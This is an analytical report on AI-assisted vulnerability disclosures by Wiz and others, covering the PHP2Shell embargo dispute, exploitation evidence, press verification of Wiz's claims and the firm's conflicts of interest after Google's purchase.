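Nils Adermann, the Foundation board member who wrote its statement, replied that Lorenc had misrepresented the evidence. The companies had seen people probing for the flaws and trying to exploit them, but nobody had confirmed a working exploit. Adermann also said that Chainguard acted without communicating with the PHP team. Both men could be right about that if Lorenc told other companies but not PHP's developers. Barnes notes that neither of them says exactly who was told, or when.

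Some later evidence supports Lorenc. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws four days before the patches, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) gives the date as 17 October. If an outsider made that attempt, the flaws were no longer secret three days before the forum post. But the attempt does not show that anyone broke in, and the Foundation says its security team had identified no working exploit when it released the fix.

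The PHP team had also planned for this situation by publicly reserving the right to release early if details leaked or attacks began. Chainguard made that decision for everyone else. If each of nearly 100 vendors could do the same, the least patient vendor would always determine the release date.

The early builds do not seem to have caused a disaster. By 30 October, the web had largely avoided a wave of mass hacks, according to Whittaker (2026) in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*. Chainguard could not have known this when it published.

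### When several teams find the same flaw

The NGINX flaws raise a more lasting problem for embargoes, because more than one team can find the same flaw. When Wiz reported the October flaw, F5 replied that another team had already reported it. Wiz reported a different NGINX flaw on 16 November, and F5 replied the next day that it already knew about it and would fix it in the release planned for 18 November. Five teams had found both flaws independently: Wiz, Ikotas Labs, Metnir, Rapid7 and Xint. One flaw had been in the code since 2015 and the other for nearly six years. Wiz found both with Atlas.

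An embargo protects people only while attackers don't know about the flaw, and each extra week of secrecy is now riskier than it used to be. When finding such flaws took rare skill, a maker could take months over a fix because nobody else was likely to find the flaw in the meantime. If five teams can now find the same old flaws at about the same time, criminals with similar AI models may be able to as well. Chainguard needed only one night and a hint that there was something to find in PHP.

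This may happen less often than these cases suggest. NGINX and PHP are among the most important programs on the internet, so many researchers examine them. A flaw in an obscure product could stay secret for much longer. Researchers who use the same models may also find the same flaws. Calif found its PHP flaw with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so it is less surprising that Calif and OpenAI reported the same cause on the same day.

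Publishing sooner also carries a risk. Dusch points out that people can now turn a patch into an exploit much faster than before, which puts anyone who receives the patch late in more danger. This is why PHP waited for its distributors even after the leak. There is now more reason to release everyone's fixes at the same time, even though there is less reason for a long embargo.

Software makers can only shorten an embargo if they can write and distribute the fix faster, and many open-source projects have few people to do this. Three developers did most of the work on PHP's code, and they had to find every place where the same mistake occurred. The PHP security team had also dealt with more than 100 reports since 1 July that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. Based on the PHP case, OpenAI has since drawn up a five-stage disclosure plan in which a project's maintainers decide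 who learns of a flaw first, as Zorz reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026).

### Scan for Good

Scan for Good, which Wiz launched on 24 September 2026, looks for weak points in live systems such as hospital booking sites. Google DeepMind is a partner, and CISA has offered guidance. Researchers can test PHP or NGINX on their own machines without affecting anyone, but they can't do that with a hospital's booking site, where a careless test could interrupt the service or reveal patients' records.

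Luttwak and Nagli say Wiz will use Red Agent and its other AI tools "where authorized". When the AI finds a problem, researchers confirm it only far enough to show that it could do real harm, then tell the organisation privately and help fix it.

In one town, a public data service had exposed personal, health and financial information about roughly 5,000 elderly residents. The researchers say they confirmed this without collecting the records in bulk. At a national archive, they found that a public web server exposed an administrator's key, which would have let a stranger read, change or delete 8.8 million files. A public hospital had left its mobile alert channel open, so anyone online could have taken control of the channel.

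Asking permission first would be a real change from the DeepSeek case, in which the researchers did not know whom to contact. The limit on confirming a problem is looser, because the researchers decide how much proof is enough. Luttwak and Nagli also describe the affected organisations only by type. This protects the organisations from embarrassment and attackers, but outsiders have to rely on Wiz's account of how far each test went.

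## How has the security press received the findings, and do the claims hold up?

Reporters depend on Wiz for much of what they know about its findings, because few of them could reproduce an attack on a cloud service and the provider has usually fixed the flaw by the time they hear about it. But they can ask the affected company whether the flaw was real and outside experts how much it matters.

### ChaosDB and DeepSeek

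Reuters broke the story of ChaosDB, the flaw that gave Cosmos DB users the keys to other customers' databases, on 26 August 2021. It had a copy of the warning Microsoft had emailed to customers, and Microsoft told it that the problem was fixed, so the story did not rest on Wiz's word. But the judgement of the flaw's severity came from Wiz's Luttwak, who told Reuters it was "the worst cloud vulnerability you can imagine". CISA soon backed the practical advice, urging Cosmos DB customers to replace their keys.

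DeepSeek's open database was harder to check because the company said nothing. Satter's report for Reuters attributed the claim to Wiz, with "Israeli cyber firm says" in the headline. Wired also asked Jeremiah Fowler, an independent researcher who specialises in exposed databases, who thought the mistake was a major risk to DeepSeek and its users. But DeepSeek had already closed the database, so he could judge only how serious such a mistake would be. Both reports relied on Wiz for the number of log entries, their contents and how quickly DeepSeek reacted.

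### What GitHub's scanner missed

In August 2026 Wiz announced a flaw at Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses other companies' data. On 18 June Snowflake had changed an automated job it ran on GitHub, and the change let any outsider run commands there. Wiz's Red Agent found the flaw five days later, during testing that Snowflake's disclosure programme allowed, and reached data from the company's internal task tracker.

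Poireault (2026), in *Wiz AI Agent Finds Critical Snowflake GitHub Repo Flaw*, quotes Snowflake's public statement that it fixed the problem immediately and found no evidence of unauthorised access. The statement is good confirmation that the flaw existed. Poireault also opens by stating as fact that GitHub's own security scanner had missed the flaw, and only later attributes the claim to Nagli, who had made it in Wiz's post the day before. Snowflake's statement does not mention the scanner, and Poireault quotes nobody from GitHub.

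Nagli may well be right, since the scanner had examined the final version of the change and the flaw still went live. But this claim most needed a second source, because GitHub belongs to Microsoft, a competitor of Wiz's owner, and GitHub's scanner does some of the same work as Wiz Code. Wiz is also the source for the claim that Red Agent did everything without human help.

### PHP2Shell on the first day

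Tzadik and colleagues published their account of PHP2Shell on 21 October 2026. They called the flaw "arguably" one of the worst in the history of software and said that PHP runs about 70% of websites.

Reporters had more material for checking this disclosure than for the earlier findings, partly because the flaws had leaked the day before. Constantin's same-day report for The Next Web used an advisory in which PHP confirmed both flaws and called updating "the only safe choice". Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors*, added that several security companies had seen attempts to use the flaws before the patches came out.

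The grander comparisons came from the companies that found the flaws. OpenAI called PHP2Shell "one of the most impactful security issues in recent memory" and presented it as proof that AI can find such flaws before criminals do. Calif, which had reported first, was more modest about AI's role. According to Constantin, it said that it used only publicly available models and that knowing PHP's history mattered more than the model.

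Krazit calls the 70% figure an estimate and attributes it to W3Techs, which surveys the technology behind websites, rather than to Wiz. It is the share of sites that use PHP, so it is a fair guide to how many needed the patch. It is a poor guide to how many an attacker could easily have broken into, because the danger depended on how each site ran PHP. PHP's advisory rated one common setup as the highest risk.

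The figure also leaves out many systems that aren't websites. Adrian Sanabria pointed out in a note to fellow security professionals that old routers, storage devices and many companies' internal tools also contain PHP. Cisco and Oracle both published lists of affected products, according to *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* (Alspach, 2026).

### The following week

In *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, Constantin (2026) reports that Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, saw thousands of attempts to exploit PHP2Shell in the ten hours before the announcement, hundreds of thousands within two hours after it, and millions by the next day. In Japan, banks and airlines took services offline.

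Few attacks seemed to succeed. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan told reporters on 22 October that they had not seen a successful attack. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of Germany's cybersecurity agency, said his colleagues had expected attackers to move much faster once the patch was out. Ryan Austin of Calif, who had helped find the flaws, also thought that exploitation had not become widespread.

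By then reporters were checking claims closely. Greig (2026) reported in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* that dozens of experts said no attempt had succeeded and most public exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. The security company Sophos had reported a successful attack but then withdrew the report. Palo Alto Networks also withdrew its report of a break-in at a European government agency. Its researchers had seen an attack on a system running a vulnerable PHP program but could not confirm that the attacker had used the new flaws to get in.

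The first good evidence of a working attack came on 24 October from Adel Karimi of the AI company Perplexity, who had set up decoy servers to attract attackers. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, Karimi recorded 35 occasions when an attacker gained a working command line on a decoy, and could match each one to the request that caused it. Jones (2026) reports in *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* that Marcus Hutchins of the security company Expel called this the best confirmation so far. But Karimi had deliberately made the decoys easy to attack, so while the result proves that criminals had an exploit that could work, it doesn't show how often it would work on a real site.

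On Monday 26 October CISA added both flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, and gave federal agencies until that Thursday to act.

Wiz reported on 27 October that it had seen a limited number of exploitation attempts, none successful, and knew of no public exploit that worked against targets in general. Some of its partners had privately shown it exploits that worked on a variety of targets, and Wiz had posted videos of its own.

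The summary at the top of the post is less careful than the text. Wiz writes there that, of the attempts it had been monitoring, "none have succeeded so far", which a hurried reader could take to mean that nobody had broken in anywhere. Karimi had published three days earlier and CISA had acted the day before. Wiz's count of attempts also depends on where its sensors are. The Delft Threat Intelligence Lab had recorded more than 50,000 attempts by the morning of 26 October, and the busiest hour of the episode was that morning.

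### The firewall attacks

Greig (2026) gives the more worrying evidence, dated 29 October, in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge*. GreyNoise, which monitors attacks across the internet, had counted at least six successful uses of the flaws. Another security company, Dream, reported that a suspected Chinese group had used PHP2Shell to get into 24 firewalls, which guard the edge of an organisation's network.

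According to Dream, the attackers started with a list of about 19,000 internet-reachable firewalls and narrowed it to 240 by country and software version. They combined an exploit they had written for that product with a Linux flaw to take full control. On 22 of the 24 firewalls, they only left themselves a way to return. They continued the attack on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

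Dream is the only source for most of this. It does not name the organisation or the firewall's maker, and it was unsure how far the attackers had got into the internal network. CISA declined to comment. Hutchins thought the campaign resembled the work of a known Chinese group.

If Dream is right about the dates, most of these attacks took place on 23 and 24 October, just as experts were telling reporters that no attack had succeeded. The experts were probably right about what they could see. Decoys and traffic filters are good at detecting indiscriminate attacks, but much worse at detecting an attacker who has selected 240 firewalls. John Hultquist of Google warned at the time that limited exploitation might already have begun and that the threat was "viable and very serious". Hultquist works for Wiz's parent company, but this evidence supports his warning.

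### A disaster averted, or an overreaction?

TechTarget was still asking in December. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, put the choice as "Real emergency or mass hysteria?"

Wiz's data gives some support to the view that fast patching prevented a disaster. The number of vulnerable machines Wiz could see on the internet each day fell by about 67% in the days after disclosure. Wiz cautions that it cannot separate the effect of patching from other causes, such as owners taking machines offline, and that changes in its scanning may have affected the count.

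The same data suggests that patching was not the main reason for the quiet. The number of organisations with at least one vulnerable machine on the internet fell by only 48% in a week, so criminals would still have had plenty of targets if the flaws had been easy to use. Filters such as Cloudflare's may have protected some of the sites that were still vulnerable, but probably not all.

Two days after the patches, freelance developer Lucas Luitjes argued in *I want my Wednesday back* (Luitjes, 2026) that the response was an overreaction. He examined the best public exploit he could find and worked out what it would take to use it on a real site. The attacker would need to know exactly which build of PHP the site ran, and other visitors' traffic would keep interfering. He estimated that attacking even a moderately popular site would take days of attempts that the owner would probably notice.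 He agreed that the flaw was critical and should be patched quickly, but he objected to "AI security vendors" telling everyone to drop everything and patch within minutes.

Luitjes says he does not write exploits for a living, and his estimate applies only to the public exploit. Better ones exist, including one from the security company Trail of Bits that its head, Dan Guido, has described as "production-grade", meaning that it works on busy servers with ordinary settings. Trail of Bits has not released it. Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs, who passed on Guido's description to SC Media UK, thinks the situation would get much worse if criminals built something similar for WordPress, the most popular program for running websites. He also conceded that the feared catastrophe had not happened.

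Jake Knott of the security company watchTowr said the real question was whether attackers were exploiting the flaws reliably and indiscriminately, and that for now the answer was a firm no. The first warnings had prepared people for that kind of attack. Several of the experts Greig interviewed instead expect most future attacks to come from skilled groups that adapt their exploits to one product. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo expects new cases for many months, particularly in old devices whose makers no longer issue updates.

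Sanabria took a middle position. He thought everyone had been lucky that the flaws were so tricky to exploit, and hoped the hype had at least helped security teams get the support they needed to patch. His view seems about right. On 21 October nobody could be sure how long criminals would take to build a reliable exploit, and Wiz and Calif already had working ones. Telling people to patch immediately was sensible given what was known then, even though the attackers turned out to be slower.

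The ranking among the worst flaws in history is harder to defend. It may fairly describe the potential damage, given how many systems run PHP, but the known damage by the end of October was a handful of successful attacks and 24 firewalls, far too little to justify the ranking. Wiz's claim, which it qualified with "arguably", also can't be strictly tested because Wiz did not say what would count against it.

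### Names and rivals

PHP2Shell has a memorable name, which most of the press used, and its own website with demonstration videos. The name helps engineers who need permission to take a website down, because it is easier to explain to a manager than two CVE numbers.

Wiz also found attack tools in circulation that used the PHP2Shell name but relied on unrelated weaknesses, so anyone counting attacks by name alone would have included those too.

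The names also help Wiz sell its products. Its posts explain how customers can use those products to find the flaw, and the pages have buttons for booking a demonstration. For PHP2Shell, Wiz credited its own Atlas, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so the announcement also promoted a model from Google, which owns Wiz. OpenAI also used the occasion to promote $1 billion in subsidised access to its security programme, and Calif's emphasis on human knowledge of PHP suits a firm that sells its researchers' expertise.

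Google's ownership worsens the conflict of interest. Google competes with Microsoft and Amazon for cloud customers, and it now employs a team best known for breaking into Microsoft's cloud. The two most serious Microsoft findings of 2026, CosmosEscape and the GitHub flaw, appeared after the purchase, so a reader might reasonably wonder whether Google chose the targets.

The timing weakens that suspicion. Wiz reported both flaws before Google completed the purchase or within days of it, and the team had concentrated on Azure since 2021, when Google did not own Wiz. Microsoft and GitHub also confirmed and fixed the flaws, so the flaws were real whatever Wiz's motives.

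Wiz's commercial interests could still affect which software the team examines and how prominently it announces the results. The usual answer is that the team has also reported problems in Google's cloud, including flaws in its PostgreSQL service. But Wiz reported those flaws in 2022, before Google owned it, so the report is weak evidence of how the team will treat Google now.
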